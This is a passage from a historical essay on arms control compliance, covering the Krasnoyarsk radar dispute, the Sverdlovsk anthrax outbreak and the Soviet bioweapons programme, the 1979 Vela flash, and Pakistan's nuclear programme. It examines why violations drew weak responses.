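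The State Department opposed declaring the radar a material breach. John Whitehead, its deputy head, thought that existing pressure was working, since construction had stopped and the Soviets had hinted that they might dismantle the radar as part of START. Max Kampelman, an arms negotiator, said the words "material breach" would signal an intention to leave the treaty, which almost nobody in the room wanted to do. Nitze expected the Soviets to use Vienna Convention procedures to delay the matter for years. The Joint Chiefs held that an unfinished building which might one day house a radar could not be a material breach.

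Both camps feared looking weak. Treasury Secretary James Baker told Reagan that he would look weak if he did not call the violation a material breach, and Webster thought the Soviets might see silence as weakness. Powell's briefing paper had raised the opposite danger, that the United States would declare a breach, do nothing, and show Moscow that the strongest legal charge available had no consequences. The second fear seems better founded, because nobody had a response ready. Powell told the meeting that they were "kind of short on programmatic responses", meaning changes to weapons programmes.

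A few days later, three members of Powell's staff made the same point more bluntly in a *Memorandum From William Heiser, William Tobey, and Robert Linhard*. They warned that reporters would ask what the United States intended to do, and that officials could end up listing everything they would not do. Earlier attempts to get departments to agree on responses to Soviet violations had mostly failed. The three advised Reagan to hold off and to order the Pentagon to prepare some options, and he did both.

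The Pentagon's report, completed late in 1988, set out eleven possible responses, including keeping old submarines and bombers in service, deploying fifty more missiles, speeding up work on missile defence and refusing to attend the next session of the Standing Consultative Commission. None met all thirteen of the Pentagon's criteria. The Pentagon had already discarded a plan to postpone the retirement of two submarines, because both would run out of fuel in 1989. In *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Carlucci*, Carlucci told Powell that the options had limited military value, that Congress was unlikely to pay for them, and that it was hard to find any that put direct pressure on Moscow. He thought the "most fitting" political response was to refuse to conclude START, a step Reagan had already announced.

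Iklé had expected the cost of a military response to deter the injured country, and this is roughly what happened. The Americans had more than five years of good evidence and a president who took a hard line on the Soviet Union, but they still could not find a military measure worth taking. On 18 January 1989, two days before he left office, Reagan noted in his diary that there was no time left to change the charge to a material breach. The Office of the Historian reprints the entry in an *Editorial Note* on the transition.

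Reagan raised the radar with the Soviet leader in person, published the charge of a violation and linked it to the largest arms treaty then under negotiation. Apart from that linkage, and perhaps the SALT II decision, the United States did nothing that was likely to leave Moscow worse off because of the radar. Critics then and since have called the American reaction muted, which is wrong about the protests but more accurate about the penalties. In one paper the Heritage Foundation accused the State Department of treating the radar as a "mere technical violation" that called only for more persuasion.

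### From a conditional offer to an admission

In July 1988 Viktor Karpov, the Soviet foreign ministry's chief arms control expert, offered to dismantle the radar if the United States agreed to observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years. He did not mention Thule or Fylingdales and still denied any violation. The Los Angeles Times article *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* suggested that the offer was a reaction to a recommendation by Reagan's advisers to declare a material breach. The minutes contain no such recommendation, since the meeting ended without agreement. The Soviet paper of November 1987 had already proposed much the same bargain as a last resort, though news of the American debate may still have affected when Moscow made the offer.

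The treaty review opened in Geneva on 24 August. Karpov had lunch that day with William Burns, the head of the American delegation, and was much franker than he had been with reporters. He accepted that the radar was in the wrong place. He suggested fitting baffles to restrict its beam, and when Burns showed no interest, he said that Moscow might have to destroy it. A few days later he asked that, if Moscow did so, the Americans not "rub its nose in it". On 30 August he said that a faction in the Kremlin strongly opposed destroying the radar, and proposed that the two countries run it together to track objects in deep space. The Office of the Historian reprints the American officials' messages describing these exchanges in another *Editorial Note*.

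Burns refused anything short of demolition, and the review ended on 31 August without a joint statement. The *United States Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) repeated that no agreement on START or on defence and space was possible while the radar existed, and that the US would "have to consider" declaring a material breach. The Soviet Union then handed the station to its Academy of Sciences and proposed making it an international space research centre. At a meeting of experts in October, Soviet officials listed six technical reasons why the radar could not give early warning, and said that it would take three or four years to finish anyway (*Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State*, Office of the Historian).

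Gorbachev went a little further in December, when he gave a speech at the United Nations and used a word that interpreters translated as "dismantle". Secretary of State George Shultz asked him about it over lunch with Reagan. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* for the lunch records that Gorbachev confirmed the translation and called it another victory for Shultz. Reagan's staff thought the announcement contained nothing new, because a civilian research station on the site would not meet American demands.

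The clear concession came nine months later, in September 1989, when Gorbachev wrote to the new president, George Bush, that the Soviet Union would take the radar down without conditions (Los Angeles Times, *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled*, 1990). On 23 October Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station, which he compared in size to the Egyptian pyramids, had been an open violation of the treaty. He said that Gorbachev's government had taken four years to establish this (The Harvard Crimson, *Soviet Minister Sees End to Warsaw*, 1989). Katayev had put the same conclusion in writing after less than two years. The radar never operated, and American officials saw the first signs of its demolition only in May 1990, almost seven years after the satellite found the site.

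### Why Moscow gave way

American pressure certainly played a part. Shevardnadze said the radar stood in the way of Soviet efforts to negotiate new arms treaties, which was the effect linkage was meant to have. When demolition began, American and Soviet officials told reporters that the aim was to clear the way for START. The Bush administration had also kept to Reagan's position, so Moscow could not expect better terms by waiting for a change of president.

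The Soviet government also badly wanted to keep the ABM Treaty. It saw the treaty as its main legal protection against Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, the "Star Wars" plan for a large missile defence, and the radar was undermining the treaty. The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* observed that the violation had strengthened the American case for pressing ahead with missile defence, and that Shevardnadze's admission removed that argument. The Soviet paper of 1987 and offer of 1988 had both asked for an American promise not to leave the treaty in exchange for the radar. Even after Moscow stopped making such a promise a condition for START, Shevardnadze claimed a right to leave START if the United States violated the ABM Treaty, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Disagreement Seen on Soviet Concession*.

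Pavel Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, found from Soviet documents that Star Wars worried Moscow but was not decisive in advancing arms control negotiations, so it would be wrong to conclude that the programme itself forced the concession. In this case, American missile defence plans gave Moscow a reason to protect the treaty, which became easier to do without an illegal radar in Siberia.

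Neither motive explains the timing very well. Washington had demanded the same thing since the early years of the dispute. It imposed no new penalty between December 1988, when Gorbachev was still offering a research centre, and September 1989, when he gave up the radar for nothing in return. The change came from Moscow. At a meeting in Wyoming that September, Shevardnadze announced the radar concession together with one on START and the ABM Treaty (The Press, *Arms treaty progress*, 1989). In the speech where he admitted the violation, he also condemned the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Gorbachev's government was disowning several of its predecessors' decisions at once, including the one to build the radar. Dmitry Yazov, the Soviet defence minister, had told the Americans in 1988 that this was not done on his watch.

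The Soviets also lost fairly little by giving up the radar. It was years from completion, and the CIA reported in 1988 that they had not repaired the previous year's weather damage. A leader would have found it much harder to give up a finished and valuable weapon.

Most plausibly, Gorbachev's change of policy made the concession possible, while linkage and the wish to save the ABM Treaty gave him reasons to make it. Without linkage, he might have left the unfinished building standing for years, but a leader like Brezhnev might have responded to linkage only with more explanations about space tracking. American persistence therefore deserves some credit for restoring compliance, but it had not deterred the violation. The officials who chose the site either expected the space-tracking story to work or thought they could live with the consequences if it failed, and they were largely right for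 about six years.

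## The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak and the Soviet biological weapons programme

In October 1989, Shevardnadze admitted that the Krasnoyarsk radar broke the ABM Treaty, but he kept quiet about the Soviet Union's continuing violation of a treaty on germ weapons. American intelligence had found strong signs of the germ weapons programme almost ten years earlier, after an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk. The United States and Britain protested, first in public and later in private, but imposed no penalty that hurt Moscow, and the programme continued after the Soviet Union collapsed.

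### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. The Soviet Union was among its first parties. The convention bans states from developing, producing, stockpiling or keeping germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. It also bans weapons and equipment for spreading them in war.

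The rule therefore depends on purpose. A laboratory may keep some anthrax to test a vaccine, but a far larger stock would be illegal, and the convention sets no numerical limit. A satellite photograph could show that the Krasnoyarsk radar faced the wrong way, but a fermentation tank looks much the same whatever its intended use. The chips in the hypothetical data centre case posed the same problem.

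The convention has no inspectorate. Under Article V, parties promise to consult each other about problems. Under Article VI, a party that suspects a breach may complain to the UN Security Council, which can investigate unless a permanent member vetoes it. The complaint should include all possible evidence. *Treaties are like Roses* (Zanders, 2022) describes a later addition that lets a party call a formal consultative meeting, which must open within 60 days. The parties worked out those details only after the dispute over Sverdlovsk had begun.

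### The outbreak of April 1979

In April and May 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a large industrial city east of the Ural Mountains. Anthrax is a bacterial disease that mainly affects grazing animals, but people can catch it through the skin, by eating infected meat or by breathing in spores. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. Inhaled spores would have suggested a leak from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in the south of the city.

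Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, settled that question after two visits to the city in 1992 and 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so they relied on other sources. They had a list of 68 dead that the Russian government used to compensate families, and they interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of those people, as well as survivors or their relatives. They also read names on gravestones and obtained pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, which showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. Together, these sources gave them usable data on 66 people who died and 11 who survived.

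They then worked out where patients had been during the day in the first week of April. They knew both the home and the workplace of 66 of the 77 patients. Of these, 57 had probably spent their days in a narrow zone that ran about four kilometres from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city, and three more lived there. The 57 included five people who lived and worked outside the zone but had attended daytime reserve classes at an army base inside it. One family confirmed from a diary that the classes began on Monday 2 April.

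That gave the earliest likely date of exposure, and the first known patient fell ill on 4 April. Weather records from the city's airport showed that the wind blew along the zone from 4 a.m. to 7 p.m. on 2 April, and seldom did so again that month. Sheep and cattle also died in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres from the compound. The earliest animal deaths with a documented diagnosis came on 5 April, too late to have started the human outbreak, although other papers mention a sheep slaughtered in late March. Meselson and colleagues concluded that the spores had escaped from the compound during the day on 2 April.

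The 1994 study proved that the spores came from the Sverdlovsk compound, but it did not establish what the staff had been doing there. Its estimate of the amount released ranged from a few milligrams to nearly a gram, depending on how many spores it takes to kill a person. Even a laboratory working on vaccines might have held that much. American analysts had assumed kilograms, and William Patrick, a veteran of the US biological weapons programme, recalled that he and other experts "hooted" at the new figure. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet programme's civilian arm, said that the compound made anthrax on an industrial scale. He told the television programme Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. The evidence that the work was illegal therefore comes mainly from former insiders.

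### The questions of March 1980

The first reports reached the West in October 1979, when a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt mentioned a germ accident. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, collected the declassified American reports that followed. The CIA wrote on 15 October that there was not enough evidence to blame an illegal store of germs. The Frankfurt paper printed more details early in 1980. American analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted messages from the previous spring, and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19 and of a visit to the city by the Soviet defence minister. By 16 January the CIA thought the case for a weapons accident had become stronger. That is probably the fairest date for detection, about nine months after the spores escaped.

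Two months later, the agencies jointly judged in the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* that the quantity released was greater than peaceful work would need. They saw a "high probability" that the facility still had an active weapons programme. The State Department dissented in part, accepting that the accident involved biological warfare stocks but finding too little evidence that the Soviets were still producing them.

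The parties to the convention were meeting in Geneva that month for its first review conference, due to end on 21 March. On 17 March, American diplomats in Moscow raised the outbreak. A State Department spokesman then spoke publicly of "disturbing indications" of a violation. Time's *Infected meat or a weapon?* treated this statement as another case of the Carter administration overreacting and sending conflicting signals.

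Moscow answered on 20 March, in a statement that Viktor Komplektov of the Soviet foreign ministry delivered in person. The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union to the Department* (1980) contains the text. Komplektov confirmed an outbreak of anthrax but said people had caught it from meat sold in breach of veterinary rules. He said the matter had nothing to do with the convention and that someone was trying to cast a shadow on the convention in the middle of the conference. As he showed the American diplomat out, he complained that everything the ambassador had said on 17 March had appeared in the press within a day.

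Washington rejected the explanation before the month ended. Beecher (1980), in *US rejects Soviet anthrax claim*, reported that the embassy would probably ask for meetings with senior Soviet biologists, and a cable of 28 March confirms that the State Department wanted confidential talks between medical and veterinary specialists. In April American diplomats heard that Moscow might invite the World Health Organization to investigate, but they suspected that the terms would keep foreigners out of Sverdlovsk. By August the department had received no satisfactory answers, and it proposed consulting the British instead. Edmund Muskie, Carter's second secretary of state, also sent the president a note, catalogued as *UK Demarche to Soviets on Sverdlovsk*, about a British protest.

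Neither government took the case to the Security Council. American officials had at least studied the idea. In about 1982 they wrote a 15-page memorandum on the legal issues in formally charging the Soviet Union, including how to bring a charge before international bodies. A Soviet veto would have blocked an investigation, but it would also have embarrassed Moscow, and the United States has often forced votes that it knew it would lose. The requirement for evidence may have mattered as much as the veto, because the American case relied on secret sources and second-hand accounts from Soviet doctors.

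The United States formally declared a violation in January 1984, about four years after detection, in the same report to Congress that covered the Krasnoyarsk radar. No international body ever declared one.

### Yellow rain and the doubts about Sverdlovsk

By then the Reagan administration had added a second, weaker charge to the one about Sverdlovsk. Refugees from Laos and Cambodia had described attacks in which aircraft dropped a yellow substance, and American officials concluded that it contained fungal toxins supplied by Moscow. A CIA estimate of February 1982 attributed thousands of deaths since 1976 to chemical and toxin attacks in the region. The Defense Intelligence Agency made both charges in *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*, a public booklet of 1986 that accused the Soviet Union of running an offensive programme and passing toxins to its allies.

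Later analysis discredited the "yellow rain" evidence. Samples of the yellow spots were full of pollen, and several scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, argued that the spots were wild bee droppings. Roberts traced much of the allies' later distrust of American evidence to this failure. It also made the charge about Sverdlovsk, which had better evidence behind it, look like another poorly supported accusation.

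Meselson already had doubts about Sverdlovsk. He had long campaigned for a ban on biological weapons, and the CIA had asked him in 1980 to examine its evidence. Analysts then believed that inhaled anthrax kills within days, so they thought inhalation alone could not explain why people kept dying for nearly two months. They supposed that the later victims had eaten meat from infected cattle. Meselson noticed that the informants had reported no cases of intestinal anthrax and began to wonder how reliable they were. An American professor who was living in the city during the outbreak had seen nothing unusual.

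The scientists and the intelligence analysts had all overlooked experiments from the 1950s in which spores sometimes stayed in monkeys' lungs for weeks before causing disease. One of the Sverdlovsk victims whom Meselson later studied fell ill and died more than a month after 2 April. Although the analysts were right about the accident, the error in their explanation gave a capable critic good reason to distrust the rest of it.

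In 1986 Meselson went to Moscow to question doctors who had treated the victims, and American officials later complained that he had not asked them "tough questions". Two years later he arranged for Soviet scientists to present their explanation, that contaminated meat had caused the outbreak, in three American cities. He called it "completely plausible and consistent" with what was known about anthrax. *The Deception Continues*, a CIA paper on their visit, criticised, among other things, the claim that more men than women had died because the head of a household got the largest portion of meat. Meselson told the Senate in 1989 that the evidence favoured the Soviet account, and changed his mind only after doing his own fieldwork.

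Official exchanges went no better. At the second review conference, in 1986, a Soviet delegate referred to a report on the outbreak. The United States asked for it and received two and a half pages. In July 1988 the State Department (1988) cabled its embassy to make clear that Moscow had to address American government concerns through official channels as well as talking to private groups. A Soviet official noticed that the embassy had left an informal paper instead of a diplomatic note and asked whether the request was "official". The reply in August came with a complaint that the Americans were late in supplying data about their own laboratories. In May 1989 the United States was still asking for clarification about the Sverdlovsk facility.

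### Pasechnik and the private approaches

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the leading institutes in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain in late October 1989. He described Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that the Soviet Union had been building since the mid-1970s, and its work on genetically engineered germs. Britain passed this on to Washington, and his account ended the argument about whether there was a programme, at least inside the two governments. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) gives the Soviet side of what followed, using papers kept by Vitaly Katayev, the official whose note had conceded the case against the radar.

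President Bush met Gorbachev at Malta five weeks after the defection and did not mention biological weapons. Soviet officials still expected questions. In January 1990 the foreign ministry circulated a draft proposing to tell the West that Sverdlovsk was under investigation and to exchange some information. Defence Minister Yazov objected on 10 January that there had been no accident at the compound and that an exchange would contradict Moscow's statements that it had never had biological weapons. Viktor Karpov, who had spoken frankly about the radar over lunch, withdrew the proposal the next day as "unfortunate ambiguous wording". Two Communist Party officials, one of them Katayev, commented that he should not have circulated it.

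The Western governments waited until 14 May, more than six months after the defection, to protest. Their ambassadors, Rodric Braithwaite and Jack Matlock, delivered a joint protest in Moscow, saying they had information about a large secret programme. The protest reached the Soviet leadership at once, and the next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of the arms industry, sent Gorbachev an account he had requested. Hoffman calls the account very selective and sees it as evidence that officials were lying to their own president as well as to foreigners.

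Two days after that, Secretary of State James Baker raised the subject with Shevardnadze in a limousine during a sightseeing trip and handed him a paper. Shevardnadze said he did not think it could be true but would check. Bush spoke to Gorbachev about it privately at Camp David on 2 June, the day after they signed an agreement to destroy most of their chemical weapons. Baker supplied another paper in July.

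Late that month a group of officials met twice in Zaikov's office to write Shevardnadze's answer. His talking points for 1 August included the sentence "We have no biological weapons." In his memoirs, Shevardnadze mentioned an unpleasant story that might have made Baker doubt his honesty, and added that "lying is always unproductive".

The approaches led to long negotiations, and in January 1991 British and American experts visited Soviet biological sites. They came away more suspicious than before. Six months later Bush and Gorbachev signed START, although Bush had good reason to think that Moscow was still hiding a biological weapons programme. Reagan had refused to sign that treaty while an unfinished radar stood in Siberia.

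### Yeltsin's admission and the trilateral process

The admission came in February 1992, weeks after the Soviet Union had ceased to exist, when Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, told Bush that the American charges were true. Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979 and believed that the KGB and the army had lied to him about the outbreak. In April he signed a law on pensions for the victims' families and a decree that committed Russia to the convention. *Izvestiya* ran the headline "This Means Work Was Under Way And We Were Deceived", which is listed in CBW Events' *USSR and the Biological Weapons Convention*.

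Yeltsin also said in an interview that the KGB chairman, Yuri Andropov, had ordered the production facilities scrapped after the accident, but that officials had instead moved the laboratories to another region. He said the work stopped only after he banned it and sent experts to enforce the ban. This account comes from one politician and flatters him, but the move he described fits what Western officials later found in Kazakhstan.

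In September 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to visit one another's non-military biological sites first and military ones later, an arrangement that became known as the trilateral process. Western teams inspected several civilian sites in Russia in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams made return visits in the West. The three governments never agreed on rules for visiting military laboratories, and the process petered out in the mid-1990s. When Frontline told Alibek's story, Russia had still not admitted Western inspectors to the compound in Sverdlovsk.

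Some of the men who had run the military side were still in charge of it. By 1998, Lieutenant General Valentin Yevstigneyev, who had joined the Sverdlovsk institute's management in 1985, was deputy head of the defence ministry's directorate for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. He told a newspaper that professionals laughed at the accident story. He said he had compared three explanations by computer, and that sabotage by someone who wanted to discredit the institute scored highest.

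Russia faced no evident penalty for keeping the military sites closed. The American and British governments had little desire to punish Yeltsin, because they wanted his help in securing thousands of nuclear warheads and his likely successors looked worse.

### Why the response was so weak

Doubtful evidence is a good explanation for the weak response in the early years. American agencies disagreed among themselves in 1980, outside scientists were sceptical, and even a proven leak of anthrax might have come from legal defensive research. But the evidence improved greatly after October 1989, when a senior insider began to describe the whole organisation, and the response became quieter. In the simple model, the probability of a costly response hardly changed even though the probability of detection rose nearly to its maximum.

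Relations with Moscow gave Carter and Bush different reasons for restraint. In 1980 relations were already very bad. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan three months before Washington asked about Sverdlovsk, and Carter had responded with a grain embargo and a campaign to boycott the Moscow Olympics, so he had few penalties left to threaten. According to the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1977–1980, Volume XXVI*, he also paid less attention to arms control outside the strategic talks once Afghanistan and the American hostages in Iran took up his time. By 1990 relations were excellent, and Bush wanted Gorbachev's consent to a united Germany and worried about Gorbachev's weakening position at home.

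The usual way to restore the balance after a violation, rearming in kind, was also unavailable because, as Roberts pointed out, the United States was not going to rebuild the biological arsenal it had renounced. Moscow therefore had nothing to lose in biological weapons if the convention collapsed. Any real threat had to involve another area, such as trade or nuclear arms, where the West had its own interests to protect.

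### Was quiet diplomacy the better choice?

There is a respectable case for Bush and Baker's decision to confront Moscow privately. A public accusation in 1990 might have forced Gorbachev into a denial he could not later take back, or strengthened generals who already thought he was conceding too much. A private one let him close the programme without humiliation if he chose to. Some observers thought the leaks of March 1980 had ruined any chance of settling the matter between diplomats, and Komplektov did make use of them. The private approach got Western experts into Soviet facilities within eight months, which ten years of public charges had not done.

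The programme's history is harder to reconcile with this defence. After the accident, the Soviet Union built up production at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan to replace Sverdlovsk's. Wampler and Blanton give the estimated capacity as 300 tons of anthrax in 220 days, using a strain three times as lethal as the old one. Washington was publicly accusing Moscow at the time, so accusation without a penalty evidently did not slow the work. The Kremlin papers show that officials used the quiet period that followed to agree on a better denial. If Yeltsin was right, the work continued for almost two years after the ambassadors' protest.

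Neither method stopped the programme, though quiet diplomacy did slightly better at getting information. The West never backed a private demand with a threatened penalty, such as withholding the START treaty until the institutes opened. That might well have failed, because Gorbachev could easily give up an unfinished radar, but the germ programme was a working organisation with powerful protectors who may not have told him everything. Delaying START would also have postponed cuts in weapons that were a greater danger to the United States. Compliance improved, as far as it did, because the Soviet state collapsed, which fits Roberts's observation that violators seldom reform without a change of regime.

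### Russia and the convention since then

Russia probably never fully returned to compliance. In its annual reports from 2021 to 2024, the State Department assessed that Russia had an offensive biological weapons programme and was violating the convention. Its *2025 Arms Control Treaty Compliance Report* (2025), from April of that year, again discusses Russia under the convention, and no 2026 edition appears to have come out. Russia denies having an offensive biological weapons programme.

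Russia has since used the convention's procedures itself. In 2022 it accused the United States and Ukraine of developing biological weapons in Ukrainian laboratories and called a formal consultative meeting, only the second ever held. The American delegation presented a detailed rebuttal to representatives of 89 countries, according to HSToday's *U.S. Refutes Russia’s Claims of Biological Weapons Development in Ukraine* (2022). The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *FCM final report* (2022) records that the participants reached no consensus on the outcome. Russia then made the first complaint to the Security Council under the convention, and only China supported it. Most governments thought the accusation baseless, but the procedure gave them no way to declare it so.

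The parties are still discussing how to strengthen the convention, and a working group held its ninth session in August 2026 (UN, *7th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, 2026). The Atlantic Council's *Five things to know about the death at Russia’s anti-plague laboratory* (2026) reports that an employee of a Russian plague research institute died in early October and that officials gave conflicting accounts of the death. Such institutes do ordinary public health work, so a death at one is not in itself a sign of a violation. The American government, which still has no right under the convention to send an inspector, officially asked Moscow for more information (Knox, *State Department requests additional information from Moscow on plague*, 2026).

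## Why governments play down evidence: the 1979 Vela flash and Pakistan's bomb

American officials had political reasons to expose violations by the Soviet Union, an adversary, but far fewer reasons to expose a friend. In September 1979 an American satellite detected what looked like a secret nuclear test, and suspicion soon fell on Israel. During the 1980s American intelligence followed Pakistan's progress towards a nuclear bomb while Washington was giving the country billions of dollars in aid. In both cases American law penalised the suspected conduct, and the president had reasons to avoid the finding that would trigger the penalties.

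### A double flash over the southern oceans

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The United States launched the Vela satellites to watch for violations. Just before 1 a.m. Greenwich time on 22 September 1979, two light sensors on Vela 6911 recorded a double flash somewhere over the South Atlantic or the southern Indian Ocean.

A nuclear explosion in the air flashes twice because its own shock wave briefly hides it. According to *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (Wright and De Geer, 2017), the fireball brightens within a fraction of a millisecond, then dims as the shock wave around it turns opaque. As the shock wave cools, it becomes transparent again and lets through a second flash, which lasts about a hundred times as long as the first. Natural processes might match the brightness or the timing, but not both.

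President Carter wrote in his diary that day that the cause was "either South Africa, Israel using a ship at sea, or nothing". Documents published in *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (Burr and Cohen, 2016) show that most of his officials leaned towards a test. By 10 October three scientists advising the CIA had judged the signals consistent with a nuclear explosion of 1.5 to 2 kilotons, roughly a tenth of the Hiroshima bomb. One of them, the physicist Richard Garwin, said he would bet two to one that it was a nuclear explosion. Gerard Smith, Carter's envoy on nuclear proliferation, believed that the intelligence agencies had "high confidence" in a small explosion. According to *Revisiting the 1979 VELA Mystery*, Cohen and Burr's report on a 2019 meeting of former officials, the CIA at one point put the probability above 90 per cent.

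The supporting evidence was weaker. The Air Force took several days to send aircraft to look for fallout, which one senior official later called "chillingly bad", and the aircraft found none. Other satellites had not detected the flash, though cloud or their position could explain that. The National Security Agency found nothing in its intercepted communications. Scientists in New Zealand thought they had found fresh fallout in rainwater, but then traced the result to contaminated samples. The satellite itself was ten years old, more than two years past its design life, and its two sensors gave different readings for the brightness of the second flash.

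Officials first suspected South Africa, because it was close by and had prepared a test site in the Kalahari Desert. But John Despres, then the CIA's senior officer for nuclear proliferation, told the 2019 meeting that South Africa did not have enough enriched uranium for the device it had designed. Israel had the material, and *A double-flash from the past and Israel's nuclear arsenal* (Weiss, 2018) argues that it was the only country with both the ability and a motive to carry out a small secret test at sea. Israel had ratified the test ban in 1964 and South Africa was also a party, so a test by either or both would have violated it.

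### The White House panel and its critics

The story became public on 25 October. At about the same time, Frank Press, Carter's science adviser, appointed a panel of scientists under Jack Ruina of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to re-examine the signal. Press limited them to technical questions, so they did not consider who might have carried out a test. In May 1980 they reported that the signal was "probably not from a nuclear explosion". They relied mainly on the mismatch between the two sensors' readings, which suggested a source close to the satellite. They thought a tiny meteoroid might have hit the satellite and knocked off debris that glinted in the sun.

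Many government scientists rejected the panel's conclusion. *Israel's 1979 Nuclear Test and the U.S. Cover-Up* (Weiss, 2011) reports that one contractor put the chance of meteoroids producing such a signal at about one in 100 billion. That figure applied to particular models of a meteoroid strike, so it did not rule out some other fault in an old satellite. The Naval Research Laboratory traced underwater sound from the same day to the area of South Africa's Prince Edward Islands. Jack Varona of the Defense Intelligence Agency called the panel's report a "whitewash". The National Security Archive (2006) has published several other government studies that disagreed with the panel.

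Carter also seems to have disagreed with the panel. On 27 February 1980, weeks after it had reached its tentative conclusions, he wrote in his diary of "a growing belief among our scientists" that Israel had tested a bomb. His administration kept referring to the panel in public.

Later research has mostly supported the critics. Wright and De Geer found that the two Vela sensors also diverged during a confirmed French test in the 1970s, though later in the flash than in 1979. The panel had compared the 1979 signal with records of twelve earlier explosions, but cut those records off where such divergences usually begin. Much of the debris from a meteoroid strike would also have flown away from the sensors' field of view. In a companion article, De Geer and Wright (2018) argued that radioactive iodine in the thyroids of some Australian sheep was consistent with fallout from a small test in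 the southern Indian Ocean. Kashkin, Odintsov and Rubleva (2022), in *Impact of nuclear explosions on the ozone layer of the Earth*, reported a trace of the shock wave in ozone data that another satellite collected 17 minutes after the flash.

At the 2019 meeting Richard Muller, the panel's youngest member, still put the chance of a nuclear explosion "as close to zero as it gets". A nuclear test now looks considerably more likely than not, most likely by Israel, but no government has confirmed a test and much of the American analysis remains secret.

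### What a finding against Israel would have cost

The test ban treaty contained no penalties, but the Glenn Amendment of 1977 required the United States to end military aid to a country that set off a nuclear explosion. The president could waive the penalty, but as Weiss points out, he would have had to face the issue first. A waiver would also have looked odd in 1979, because Carter had cut off aid to Pakistan that year for importing nuclear equipment, even though Pakistan was still years from being able to test a bomb.

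Punishing Israel for a proven test would have angered many Jewish voters a year before an election and might have undone the peace treaty between Israel and Egypt, which Carter had brokered six months earlier. Ignoring the test would have angered Arab governments. The United States and Israel had also had a private understanding since 1969 that Washington would not press Israel about its nuclear weapons if Israel kept them out of sight. A confirmed test would have made that arrangement very hard to keep up. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Double Flash* (2019) reports that contributors to a *Foreign Policy* collection on the incident believe this is why Carter's administration refused to admit what had happened.

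Uncertainty also helped the United States deal with South Africa. After the panel reached its tentative conclusion in January 1980, the State Department decided to resume talks with Pretoria about its nuclear programme. The administration was also worried about the SALT II treaty, which was awaiting a vote in the Senate. Weiss suggests that a test the United States could detect but not confirm would have raised doubts about whether the country could catch Soviet cheating.

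None of this proves that anyone told the panel what to find. Muller called the idea "laughable", and Garwin, who had bet in October that the flash was a nuclear test, signed the report after months of work on the evidence. But a former government analyst remembered Ruina saying in 1985 that his job on the panel had been to see whether there was any explanation other than a nuclear one. Despres may have given the best account. He said that justifying action required much stronger proof than the intelligence could supply, and that because this suited everyone, pressure was unnecessary.

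Officials did put pressure on at least one person outside the panel. Leonard Weiss, who has written much of the case that the flash was an Israeli test, was then an aide to Senator John Glenn. He says an official told him his reputation would suffer if he kept calling the flash a nuclear test. Weiss has a stake in the argument, since his work for Glenn on nuclear proliferation led to an earlier Glenn amendment in 1976, according to the U.S. Senate's introduction to his oral history. But his account fits the papers from 1979. One, from the State Department that October, suggested that even a 15 to 30 per cent chance of a technical malfunction would make a big difference to the options.

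If the flash was a test, the United States detected it within hours, yet in more than four decades it has never formally acknowledged a nuclear explosion, as *The 1979 Vela incident* on Ynetnews notes. Washington briefed its main allies within days and the Soviet Union at the end of October, but no treaty partner declared a violation or imposed a penalty. Nobody has produced good evidence of a later Israeli test in the atmosphere. This is weak evidence that compliance was restored, because some of Weiss's sources describe the September explosion as the last of several, and Israel may have stopped because it had learned what it needed.

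### Pakistan and the yearly certificate

In building a bomb, Pakistan broke assurances it had given Washington and failed to meet conditions that American law attached to aid. It did not violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, because it never joined. The case is still useful because, from the late 1970s, American intelligence had a fairly clear view of the enrichment plant at Kahuta and of the agents who bought parts for it abroad.

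The Symington Amendment of 1976 barred most US aid to countries that imported enrichment equipment without full international safeguards, and Carter applied it to Pakistan in April 1979. Eight months later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed to send weapons to the Afghan resistance through Pakistan. Carter offered $400 million in aid, which Pakistan's military ruler, Zia ul-Haq, dismissed as "peanuts". In 1981 Ronald Reagan agreed to provide $3.2 billion in aid over six years and to sell Pakistan F-16 fighters, and Congress let him waive the Symington Amendment until 1987.

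Reagan's officials confronted Zia in private. In 1982 the envoy Vernon Walters showed him evidence that Pakistani agents were trying to buy bomb components. Zia denied it and gave his word that Pakistan was not developing a weapon. Walters reported that Zia either did not know the facts or was a superb and patriotic liar. In 1984 Reagan wrote to Zia asking him not to enrich uranium beyond 5 per cent, which is enough for power stations but far below what a bomb needs. Zia gave assurances, but Pakistan went past the limit and US aid continued.

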